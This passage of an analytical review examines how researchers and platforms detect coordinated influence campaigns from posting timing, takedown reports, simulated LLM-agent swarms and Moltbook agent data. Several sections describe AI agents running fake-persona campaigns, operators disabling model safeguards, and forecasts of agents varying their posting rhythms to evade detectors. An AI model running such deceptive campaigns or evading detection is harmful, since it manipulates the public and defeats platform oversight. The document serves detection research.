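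To find out how much the guess matters, they built a method that makes its assumptions adjustable. For each reshare, it gives every earlier account in the cascade a probability of being the source:

p = γ · (follower share) + (1 − γ) · (recency share).

The follower share is the account's followers divided by the total followers of all the candidates. The recency share is the account's Δ^(−α) divided by the sum of Δ^(−α) over all the candidates, where Δ is the number of seconds since a candidate posted or reshared. Suppose account A has 900 followers and posted 100 seconds ago, while account B has 100 followers and reshared 10 seconds ago. With α = 2, the probability that B is the source is 77% if γ is 0.25 and 32% if γ is 0.75.

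DeVerna and colleagues applied the new method to the data from Vosoughi and colleagues, building 100 versions of each cascade under each of nine settings. Most cascades had no retweets, and only 28,062 had the three or more posts that make it necessary to guess who retweeted whom. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, the new method's versions shared on average less than a fifth of their links with the trees from the follower rule. Versions built with identical settings differed from each other about as much. The distributions of depth, maximum breadth and structural virality differed significantly in 122 of 135 comparisons between methods. Giving more weight to recency made the trees deeper and narrower and increased their structural virality.

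The choice also changes which accounts appear influential. In Twitter data from the 2022 US midterm elections, influence rankings based on the platform's record and on the rebuilt trees had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33. On Bluesky, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.61. At worst, the two lists of the top 5% most influential Twitter accounts overlapped by about 10%.

These figures measure disagreement, not error, because nobody outside the platforms has the true trees. Even platforms can't always tell which post led someone to reshare. Researchers working with Meta rebuilt about a billion Facebook trees from records of whose reshare button each person clicked. But someone may see a friend's reshare, open the original and click the button there. The platform then records the original as the source, although the friend's reshare drew the person in.

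### What shape adds to size and speed

Coordinated accounts may appear closer to the original post largely because they reshare faster. The first person to reshare a post can only be one step from it, whatever rule is used to guess the tree. The second can be at most two steps away, and the tenth at most ten. Accounts that usually reshare early therefore end up near the top of a guessed tree even if they are otherwise ordinary. The British study didn't compare coordinated accounts with others that retweeted equally early, which would have separated position from speed.

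For an outside investigator, a guessed tree adds little to a cascade's size and the times of its reshares. It can also mislead, as in the case of the ten accounts that follow each other. A platform with click records could check whether the same accounts always go directly to a client's posts while other early resharers arrive through friends. Timestamps don't contain that information. None of these studies tested whether such a check would catch a campaign that tests of size and speed had missed.

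## What do takedown reports say about timing?

Most of the studies so far tested their methods on campaigns that others had already exposed. Takedown reports, which platforms, AI companies and investigators publish after they remove or uncover a network, can show whether timing helped anyone find a campaign. To judge that, a reader needs to know how the investigators found the network, what they published about its timing, and whether an outsider could check it.

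### Who can see what

DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. Outside researchers can't see these, but they can follow a campaign from one platform to another. DiResta helped analyse takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 takedown studies between 2019 and 2024.

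An AI company sees the operators' prompts and the drafts they receive. In one Iranian case, OpenAI compared a draft its models had generated with an article on a website, which only someone with the draft could have done. The operator had apparently reworded the text before publishing it, but a comparison of meaning indicated that the article was very likely a rewrite of the draft.

| Investigator | Can see | Usually can't see |
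|---|---|---|
| Platform | Times of posts and logins, IP addresses, devices | Prompts, activity on other platforms |
| AI company | Prompts, drafts, times of requests | Platform logins, text from other companies' models |
| Outside researcher | Public posts and their times, on many platforms | IP addresses, devices, prompts that haven't leaked |
| Police with a warrant | Private records of the accounts they search | Accounts they don't yet suspect |

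Platforms and outsiders can both see posting times, so a claim about timing should be easy to check if the investigators name the accounts and the posts are still available somewhere.

### Meta mentions timing but does not measure it

Meta still publishes threat reports, though less often than before. Its list of them (Meta, 2026) shows quarterly reports until May 2025, one in December 2025 covering two quarters, and one in March 2026. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced a twice-yearly schedule and attributed it to new reporting duties, including those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

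The next report, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), came out in August and mostly covers the first half of the year. It describes twelve influence networks that Meta removed, as well as the continuing activity of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022. All the networks used generative AI in some way, from profile photos to automated production of text and video.

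Meta writes that it identified the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, but it doesn't list the signals. It explains how its investigators came across the network in only four of the twelve cases, and three of those explanations refer only to Meta's own investigations. Meta found the fourth network, which promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, after reviewing information from OpenAI.

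Takedown reports mention timing only in passing. One network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, included accounts that posted identical narratives "in very short succession", which Meta took as a sign of scripting. A Russian network aimed at Hungary's election renamed its dormant Facebook Pages simultaneously just before it began campaigning. It had only four Pages, so one person could have renamed them all. A third network ran the same advertisements at the same time as other known Russian operations.

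All three show accounts doing the same thing together, but Meta gives no intervals, no count of repetitions and no estimate of how often unrelated accounts would do the same. "Very short succession" could mean two seconds or ten minutes, and that difference could change which accounts a method flags.

The network best suited to timing analysis came from Israel and had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write comments that fitted the posts of the network's main accounts. The comments could all differ, so text matching might miss them. But the commenters kept returning to the same few accounts, so a method that links accounts commenting under the same post might have connected them. Meta doesn't report how quickly the comments arrived, and outsiders can't collect them from the site now that Meta has removed the accounts.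 Meta does publish threat indicators on GitHub so that others can search for traces of the same operators.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted about AI data centres, including their effect on electricity prices. News outlets quickly picked up the claim, as in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, Craig Hale pointed out that X had not said who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people saw them or what the other accounts were doing.

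X named no accounts, so outsiders had no list from which to gather posting times. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes a partial check by Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University. He took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's published screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

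Most of the methods in the earlier sections don't work on such short histories. Li's analysis, for example, would have excluded all these accounts for posting too little. The hashtag search worked because the operators had reused an unusual word. The posts did cluster within a few days, but several linked to local news about an electricity auction, and real residents might have reacted to that news just as quickly.

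In June, OpenAI had already exposed what Linvill considers the same campaign. Its report, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), describes accounts that wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The language of the prompts was a clue that was not visible on X. DiResta adds that OpenAI linked the operators to a private Chinese technology company and found no evidence that their posts had spread much beyond the operation.

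Before it became X, Twitter gave outsiders more data. *China, Which Bans Twitter and Facebook, Is Running a Covert, Anti-Hong Kong* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that Twitter identified 936 accounts in a Chinese state campaign against the Hong Kong protests, plus a spam network of about 200,000 accounts. In October 2022, according to DiResta, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had received no likes. Researchers can test timing methods on a full set of tweets, but not on an announcement like the one X made in August.

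### The Justice Department's 968 accounts

The US Justice Department (2024) announced in July that it had, with court authorization, seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to an AI-assisted Russian bot farm. According to the department, the state broadcaster RT developed the system and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to invent people, many supposedly American, and posted pro-Russian messages in their names. X suspended the remaining accounts.

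The announcement contains no posting hours, bursts or reaction times, and no explanation of what first drew investigators to the accounts. Outsiders can examine other evidence, because the department published the affidavits behind the search and the seizure, and the FBI and its Canadian and Dutch partners issued a technical description of the software. Such evidence can identify the organisation behind a network, which posting times alone can't do.

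### Two reports that publish times

Two outside investigations of AI-written replies on X contain timing data. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) examined at least 686 accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts, mostly supporting Republican candidates. The accounts only replied to other people's posts and ignored anyone who answered them.

Linvill and Warren chart the network's daily output and the date of each account's first post. Output stayed low until June 2024 and rose sharply around the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump at the end of that month. On several later days, the accounts posted more than 1,000 replies about the presidential race. They also posted about smaller subjects for limited periods, including a Senate primary in Ohio, a House primary in Arizona and a World Health Organization treaty.

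Switching subjects together is consistent with central control, but real supporters also become more active around debates and elections. Linvill and Warren don't compare the network's daily output with that of ordinary accounts discussing the same races, so the charts can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their clearest evidence came from replies that mistakenly included fragments of the operators' instructions or were signed "Dolphin", the name of a language model with few safety restrictions. The network first used an OpenAI model and switched to Dolphin in June 2024. Operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no prompts for any AI company to inspect.

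The second investigation, Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025), has more detail. It covers at least 400 accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, coined the title for a variant of "copypasta" (text that people copy and paste around the internet) in which a language model turns one instruction into many slightly different posts. For example, replies about the White House press secretary repeatedly called her "honest" and "transparent" in differently worded sentences.

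Alethea's software detected some of the coordination from account attributes and posting behaviour, but the varied wording made the rest of the network harder to find. The company published four kinds of timing evidence:

- **Reply delay.** The accounts often replied 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, and sometimes within a minute.
- **Hours.** They were active between about 8:00 and 20:00 US Eastern time, mostly between 9:00 and 18:00.
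- **Days.** They posted very little at weekends.
- **Creation dates.** Most of the accounts belonged to batches that the operators had created on a single day.

A person could easily post after a delay of five to fifteen minutes, and the posting hours are normal for people in the United States. An operator in Moscow posting by hand would have had to work from 15:00 to 3:00, but a program could post at those times from anywhere.

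The quiet weekends are more unusual. If the accounts had posted evenly through the week, about 29% of their posts would have fallen on Saturday or Sunday. Alethea sees the working-week pattern as further evidence of coordination. But if accounts post only replies, their timing depends partly on when the accounts they reply to post, and politicians, press secretaries and news outlets publish less at weekends. A fair null model would be based on ordinary people's replies to the same posts, and Alethea's report doesn't include one.

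Looking for pairs of accounts that posted at the same time would have been difficult because the network averaged only 390 posts a day, about one per account. Two accounts that each post once a day, at random moments within the same 12 hours, will post in the same two-minute interval only about once a year by chance. But if both reply to the same post, with delays spread evenly between 5 and 15 minutes, they will share an interval about one time in five. Timing could therefore have exposed the network if its accounts often replied to the same posts, but Alethea doesn't report how often they did.

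The creation dates are probably the strongest of the four signs. Alethea considered whether a major event had led many people to join X at once, but rejected this explanation because no large enough event matched the dates. Looking for batches of creation dates works only for some networks, though. The accounts that Linvill and Warren studied had joined at a steady rate over several months, so this method would probably have missed them. Operators can also obtain older accounts. Meta suspects that a network run from France and Spain got some of its profiles from account farms. It also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it believes were being aged for later use.

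Timing linked accounts whose messages conflicted. In May and June 2025, about 140 of the accounts Alethea identified praised the administration for promising to release files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The cluster then nearly stopped posting from late June until early July. After the Justice Department announced on 7 July that it would release no "client list", some of the accounts defended the decision and others attacked it. Grouping accounts by opinion would have separated them, even though their creation dates fell in the same batches and they had gone quiet over the same period.

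Outsiders can check part of this work. Alethea publishes charts of posting hours and links to about twenty of the posts, but not a list of the accounts or the full posting data. X had suspended at least 70 accounts before the investigation ended.

### Campaigns with little synchrony to detect

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. The first, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, came from Russia and operated in Latin America. Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

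The operators ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Local employees, apparently unaware that they worked for Russians, wrote much of its material, so the timing of their work would have looked human.

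OpenAI learned how the campaign worked from what its operators typed into ChatGPT, which they used mainly to write progress reports to an unidentified superior. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the reports covered pay scales and decisions to hire and fire staff, which led OpenAI to conclude that the operators controlled the centre. In most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators use its models for campaign material, so even a perfect detector of ChatGPT's writing would have missed much of the campaign.

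Some of the fakes needed only one sender. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools in May 2026, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. A single email has no synchronised timing to detect, and real journalists wrote the later articles.

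In the second campaign, Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one every four or five days. Editors decided when each article appeared, so the publication times reflect the outlets' schedules more than the operators'. The same article appearing on several sites at once would not by itself indicate coordination, because ordinary syndication also produces that pattern.

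The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These comments are the part of the campaign that a timing method could most plausibly have caught, since several accounts might have posted them at about the same time. The comments drew few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers a third campaign, the one behind the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* gives the campaign's rating as the low end of level 3.

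| Activity | Rating | What a timing method could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | 5 | A few planted fakes and the work of real employees |
| Bogus Bylines: articles | 4 | Publication dates that editors chose |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Posts by fake personas on several platforms |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | 2 | Batches of comments |

Dark Clark was the first campaign OpenAI placed in category 5. Its fakes prompted fact-checks and official denials, including one from the Bolivian government after a fabricated recording about cutting off the water supply to La Paz. The ratings are still judgements, and they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI also warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it couldn't accept their claims of success.

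The ordering in the table also appears in a larger set of cases. Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed over two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the same difference. The 30 campaigns include only operators who used ChatGPT and got caught, so they may not represent other campaigns. Among them, synchrony is easiest to look for in the campaigns that relied on fake accounts, which usually reached fewer people.

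Outsiders could check some of this. OpenAI didn't name the outlets, but NPR identified two, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos.

### Did Russian bots fall silent?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's far-right AfD party and Reform UK. Six of the most shared posts together drew 6.3 million views. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, published on 13 October by the social media analysis company Graphika, tested the claims.

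The argument resembles a natural experiment. If someone cuts the power to a building and certain accounts go quiet, the accounts probably depended on that building. Drawing that conclusion requires measuring the accounts' activity before and after the power cut. The chart that most people cited, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, instead showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from the crawler that collects web pages for Yandex's search engine. The crawler stops when Yandex goes offline, whatever happens to social media accounts. One popular version of the chart carried the Reform UK logo, although it contained no data about the party.

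Graphika then counted posts in its AfD communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts, down 4% from the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. But the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next over the previous 11 weeks. Comparing two Sundays also avoided mistaking the normal difference between weekdays and weekends for an effect of the strikes.

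The most viewed claim about the AfD came from Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament. He posted a chart on which activity around the party fell by 30% and then by 56%. The chart named neither a platform nor a source. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day.

The total number of posts can stay steady even if a small group of accounts disappears. If 25 of the 1,037 accounts had been Russian-run and had posted at the average rate, losing them would have reduced the total by only 2.4%, well within the normal variation. Graphika therefore also looked at individual accounts, and found that none of the communities in the viral claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. This rules out the collapse that the claims described, but not the loss of a few minor accounts. Graphika found the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities,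 which none of the claims had mentioned. Outsiders can repeat the part of the test that used public Reddit counts, but not the part that used Graphika's own map of communities.

Silence is more informative when investigators already know which accounts belong to a campaign. Meta saw Doppelganger's daily activity stop in late January 2026 and resume more than a month later, aimed at a new country, Hungary. The pause shows that somebody could switch the operation off and redirect it. Meta could observe this only because it had already identified Doppelganger by other means. The posts about Yandex were instead attempts to identify the accounts from a supposed silence.

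### How much detection by timing is on record

| Source | How the network came to light | Published timing evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, 2024 | Not explained in the announcement | None in the announcement | Affidavits, technical advisory |
| Linvill and Warren, 2024 | Not explained; leaked prompts confirmed the use of AI | Daily output, dates of first posts | Charts, example posts |
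| Alethea, 2025 | Partly from account attributes and posting behaviour | Reply delays, hours, weekdays, creation dates | Charts, about twenty linked posts |
| Meta, August 2026 | Mostly unexplained; one lead from OpenAI | Brief remarks without figures | Threat indicators |
| X, August 2026 | Not explained | None | Clemson's archive |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Operators' use of ChatGPT | Dates of the first and last articles | Published articles, fact-checks |

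These investigators mostly used timing as supporting evidence, alongside shared creation dates, stolen photographs, leaked prompts and technical records. None credits posting times alone with exposing a network. Alethea comes closest, but its software also used account attributes.

The public record may understate how much platforms use timing. Meta's "behavioural signals" could easily include synchrony, and a platform that published its time window would tell operators how far apart to space their posts. But an unpublished method can't count as evidence that timing works. Alethea, and Linvill and Warren, published timing data, but without a comparison group of ordinary accounts. Only Graphika compared a supposed timing signal with normal variation, and the signal disappeared.

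## Do campaigns run by AI agents keep time differently?

In most of the campaigns investigators have exposed, people decided what to do and used AI to help with the writing. That was still largely true of the two OpenAI described in October 2026. An AI agent can take over more of the work, including the choice of when to post. If agents time their posts differently from people and simple scripts, detectors tuned on older campaigns could miss them.

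### The forecast

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) forecast that groups of AI agents will escape detectors built to catch bots that post copied content. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims in varied words, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

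Schroeder and colleagues argue briefly that agents can avoid the similarity that coordination detectors look for if each has its own face, slang and posting rhythm. They therefore expect "heterogeneous posting rhythms" to help swarms evade older detectors that look for synchrony.

They support this with reasoning and don't report a swarm that has done it. They also say the harms they describe are conditional and may not occur. The forecast is plausible, partly because it requires little of the technology. A few lines of code can already vary when accounts post by adding a random delay. Agents could add variation that fits the character, such as having a supposed nurse in Ohio post after her shifts.

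Other features of a swarm could leave traces in its timing. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to be present around the clock, which would leave no sleep gap in an account's activity. They also expect a swarm to synchronise periodically with a central node, which could cause many agents to change subject or start posting soon after each update. Operators who thought of these traces could hide them.

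Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to search live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination. They expect operators to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, which also often act in bursts, so they recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms before real swarms change.

### Reports of agent-run campaigns

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 18 September 2026) describes real campaigns of this kind, citing US officials and security researchers. According to these sources, operators in Iran, China and Israel used Chinese AI models that anyone can download, and in most cases switched off the safeguards. They then released hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The officials said this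 was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reprints more of the article. The Iranian accounts, which had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes against the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. The sources considered the Iranian and Chinese campaigns state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents created thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming election, and they published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

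IntelEye used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the activity a safety experiment and conceded that his company should have told the platforms about it. Meta said it had removed most of the accounts.

Part of this story is probably based on the threat report that Meta published in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes an Iranian network in that report with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. The network also posed as ordinary Americans and shared anti-Republican memes. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US* (2026) reports that about 79,400 accounts followed it, almost exactly the figure in the *Times*.

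If this is the same network, the two descriptions differ on how much the AI did. According to Axios, Meta said the operators used AI to create some of the content, including memes. The officials who spoke to the *Times* said agents opened and ran the accounts. Both could be right, since the officials may have seen activity on X and TikTok that Meta could not see. But one person could run 35 accounts by hand, so the public evidence that agents were in control comes mainly from unnamed sources.

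None of these reports contains posting times. The *Times* wrote that agents "rapidly" filled the accounts with posts but gave no intervals, and "rapidly" could mean a few posts a minute or a few an hour. So the reports can't confirm or refute the forecast about varied rhythms.

These details suggest which timing tests would be worth running. The Iranian accounts tagged journalists and politicians, so looking for accounts that mentioned the same people within a short time might have linked them. That method did well in the benchmark by Iannucci and colleagues. Some IntelEye accounts supported Netanyahu and others opposed him, and timing could have connected the two groups, as it did for the pro-Trump accounts that disagreed about the Epstein files. Only the platforms have the data to run these tests.

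### A simulation of ten campaign agents

Researchers can observe a campaign directly by simulating one. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which ran a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed it.

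Each simulation ran for 50 steps. At every step, the agents received recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, reshare or follow someone. The researchers ran three versions that differed in what the campaign agents knew:

- **Common goal.** Each agent knew the campaign's aim but not who else was working on it.
- **Known teammates.** Each agent also knew which accounts belonged to the campaign.
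- **Joint strategy.** Every five steps, the agents reviewed how their recent posts had done and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five and gave it to all of them.

To see whether the agents coordinated without being told how, Orlando and colleagues compared the posts reshared by the two agents in each pair. They used TF-IDF and cosine similarity, which detectors also use on real accounts.

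| | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reshared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reshares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in meaning of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The campaign agents reshared more of the same posts once they could identify their teammates, and still more when they planned together. Some explained their choices, and one gave as its reason for resharing a post that several teammates had already engaged with it. Agents can therefore converge on the same posts by copying their teammates, without a schedule or central command.

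The first column is perhaps the most useful for detection. Agents that didn't know their teammates still directed 82% of their reshares to them, whereas choosing at random among the 49 other agents would have given about 18%. The ten campaign agents had the same goal and, at first, were the only ones using the hashtag, which probably made it easy for them to find one another's posts. Even if an operator doesn't tell agents who their teammates are, their reshares may still link them.

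Real supporters of one candidate also share a goal and a hashtag, and the paper's baseline isn't designed to represent them. Of the 780 possible pairs of ordinary agents, 400 are pairs of political opponents, who would have little reason to reshare the same posts. If the baseline of 0.11 averages over all pairs, comparing the campaign with 20 like-minded ordinary agents would be fairer and would show a smaller gap. Differences in activity could also account for part of the gap, as in the tests by Silva and colleagues.

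The differences between the three versions are also less certain than they look. Orlando and colleagues report that the rise from 0.28 to 0.31 is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. Their test counts every pair of agents as a separate observation, but a simulation has only 45 pairs, the pairs share members, and agents in the same run influence each other. They ran each version three times and report standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05, at least as large as the rise itself. They did not test the network measures for significance because three runs were too few, and the same caution would suit the reshare figures.

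The main limitation for studying timing is that the simulation has no clock, so it cannot test a detector with a one-minute time window. Orlando and colleagues write that the resharing became more synchronised, but their measure shows only that agents reshared the same posts. Two agents that reshared a post 30 steps apart would score as highly as two that did so in the same step. Every agent also took a turn in every step, so none could sleep, post in bursts or stagger its activity.

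The result is still relevant to the forecast by Schroeder and colleagues. Varied rhythms defeat detectors that need accounts to act at the same moment, but a detector that ignores time and compares only what accounts reshare could still find agents like these. However, these agents were assigned to promote a candidate, not to avoid detection. A campaign that can keep writing original posts also doesn't need to reshare.

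### Bursts among real agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides real timestamps on a much larger scale. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) collected 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments by 11,874 agents between 28 January and 26 February 2026. It searched the data for "coordination episodes", defined by default as at least five different agents commenting on or upvoting the same post within ten minutes, with overlapping windows merged into one episode.

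The 5,479 episodes found on posts averaged 8.78 agents and lasted about four minutes on average. Posts with an episode received 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts without one, and appeared 243% more in the site's feeds.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that coordinated agents are common and very effective on Moltbook. Mukherjee and colleagues write that coordination need not be malicious and that the labels they derive from spam flags and bursts are not ground truth. There are further reasons to doubt that most of these episodes involved any coordination.

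For most of this period, Moltbook's agents woke every 30 minutes. Suppose 15 agents wake at unrelated times, and each comments on a new post when it first sees it. All 15 comments will arrive within half an hour, so at least one of the three ten-minute intervals in that half hour must contain five or more. Any post that 15 agents comment on in this way will therefore produce an episode, even if the agents are unconnected.

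The site's own accounts, which have no need to hide, also contributed. When the researchers excluded activity linked to known system accounts, such as those that maintain the platform, the number of coordinated posts fell by more than half, from 5,479 to 2,375.

The gain in engagement comes largely from the method. Mukherjee and colleagues pick out posts that received a burst of activity, then count that burst as part of the early engagement. The average post in the dataset has about 1.8 comments, while the average episode involves 8.78 agents. Even if nobody else had responded, posts with an episode would have had roughly 400% more engagement than the average post. The increase in feed appearances doesn't have this problem, but they measured it from only 31 snapshots, taken about ten and a half hours apart, and present it as an association.

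The abstract's figure of 98.33% for episodes lasting under 24 hours also seems inconsistent with the reported average duration of four minutes. If the other 1.67% lasted a day or longer, they alone would raise the average to at least 24 minutes. The percentage may instead describe how soon after a post's publication the episodes occurred.

The number of episodes also depends on the settings. Widening the window from five to ten minutes reduced the count from 7,485 to 5,010 with a minimum of three agents, but raised it from 3,040 to 5,479 with a minimum of five. Merging overlapping windows could explain some of this, since a wider window can join two episodes into one. The count therefore doesn't measure how much coordination there was.

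The default threshold of five accounts would also miss a likely case of manipulation. Li found four Moltbook accounts commenting on the same posts, typically 12 seconds apart. They would meet the threshold only if another agent happened to join in.

MoltGraph is useful because it records the order and timing of real agents' actions and shows how dense innocent activity can be on a site full of agents. But a detector also needs examples of hidden campaigns, and the dataset contains no confirmed ones.

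### Comparing two presidential debates

In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) inferred from real posts that campaigns have already changed their timing. They compared tweets posted between 16:50 and 23:59 on the days of two US presidential debates, 26 September 2016 (1,063 tweets) and 10 September 2024 (132,923 tweets).

Cho and Yoon grouped tweets by semantic similarity into clusters, each representing one narrative, and counted how many tweets appeared at exactly the same time as another. Across all subjects, simultaneous tweets were common in 2016 and rare in 2024. Within a single cluster, the reverse was true. They concluded that campaigns had moved from synchronizing tweets across all subjects to synchronizing them within particular narratives, and that this shift was consistent with the use of generative AI. They stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause.

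A simple null model gives a baseline for these results. If tweets arrive at random moments throughout the 430 minutes, the chance that a tweet coincides with another depends only on the number of tweets and the precision of the timestamps.

| Tweets compared | Number | Share that coincided | Share expected by chance | Precision of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, all subjects | 1,063 | 91.0% | 92% | Minute |
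| 2024, all subjects | 1,063 (random sample) | 8.3% | 4% | Second |
| 2016, one cluster | 15 | 13.3% | 3% | Minute |
| 2024, one cluster | 616 | 62.5% | 2% | Second |

The last column explains most of the difference between the first two rows. Cho and Yoon describe up to 16 tweets in 2016 as appearing in the same second, but the times seem to be recorded only to the minute. Their 1,063 tweets have only 334 distinct times, fewer than the 430 minutes in the period. A copy of the 2016 file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, confirms this, giving times such as "19:58" with no seconds. The 2024 sample has 1,017 distinct times, so its times must be more precise than a minute.

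The 2016 figure therefore counts tweets posted in the same minute, while the 2024 figure counts those posted in the same second. With times recorded to the minute, about 92% of 1,063 unrelated tweets would coincide with another, and the observed figure was 91%. If Cho and Yoon had also rounded the 2024 times to the minute, roughly nine in ten of those tweets should have coincided. The apparent collapse of broad synchrony is mostly due to the more precise timestamps.

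Tweets in the 2016 data are somewhat more clustered than random arrivals at a constant rate would be. One minute contained 16 tweets and 14 minutes contained at least nine, whereas random arrivals would rarely exceed eight or nine in any minute. Either coordination or a rush of tweets about the same news could cause this clustering.

The sampling creates another problem. To match the size of the 2016 data, Cho and Yoon kept only one in 125 of the 2024 tweets. Both tweets in a simultaneous pair would end up in the sample only about once in 15,600 times. Even if 26 accounts had posted in the same second, the sample would have only about a 2% chance of including two or more of their tweets. In the full 2024 data, which average five tweets a second, nearly every tweet would coincide with another. The result for all subjects could therefore be almost anything between 8% and 99%, depending on how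 many tweets the researchers kept.

For the cluster comparison, the researchers used the full data and selected the most synchronised cluster from each year, which gave them 15 tweets from 2016 and 616 from 2024. A cluster of 15 tweets can't contain 26 simultaneous ones, however well coordinated it is. The researchers also set the minimum cluster size at five tweets for 2016 and 60 for 2024, so only the 2024 clusters were certain to be large.

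The 2016 cluster may be an example of coordination within a narrative. It appears to consist of 15 accounts that retweeted the same joke about a public library and a hazmat suit. They did so in 14 different minutes, so a rule that links only accounts retweeting in the same minute would connect just two of them. A window of several hours would connect all 15.

The 2024 cluster is harder to dismiss. Even if all 616 tweets had appeared within a single hour, chance would have put only about 16% of them in the same second as another, and the real figure was 62.5%. Some of these tweets almost certainly came from software that posted for many accounts at once. But Cho and Yoon don't identify the accounts or say what the tweets were about. Spammers could produce this pattern, and so could a news company that publishes one headline through many local accounts.

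The two collections cover different kinds of accounts. The 2016 file contains only accounts that Twitter had tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The 2024 file contains election tweets from anyone, so most of them probably came from ordinary users, journalists and news outlets. Comparing the two can't show how campaigns changed, because only the 2016 file is known to contain one.

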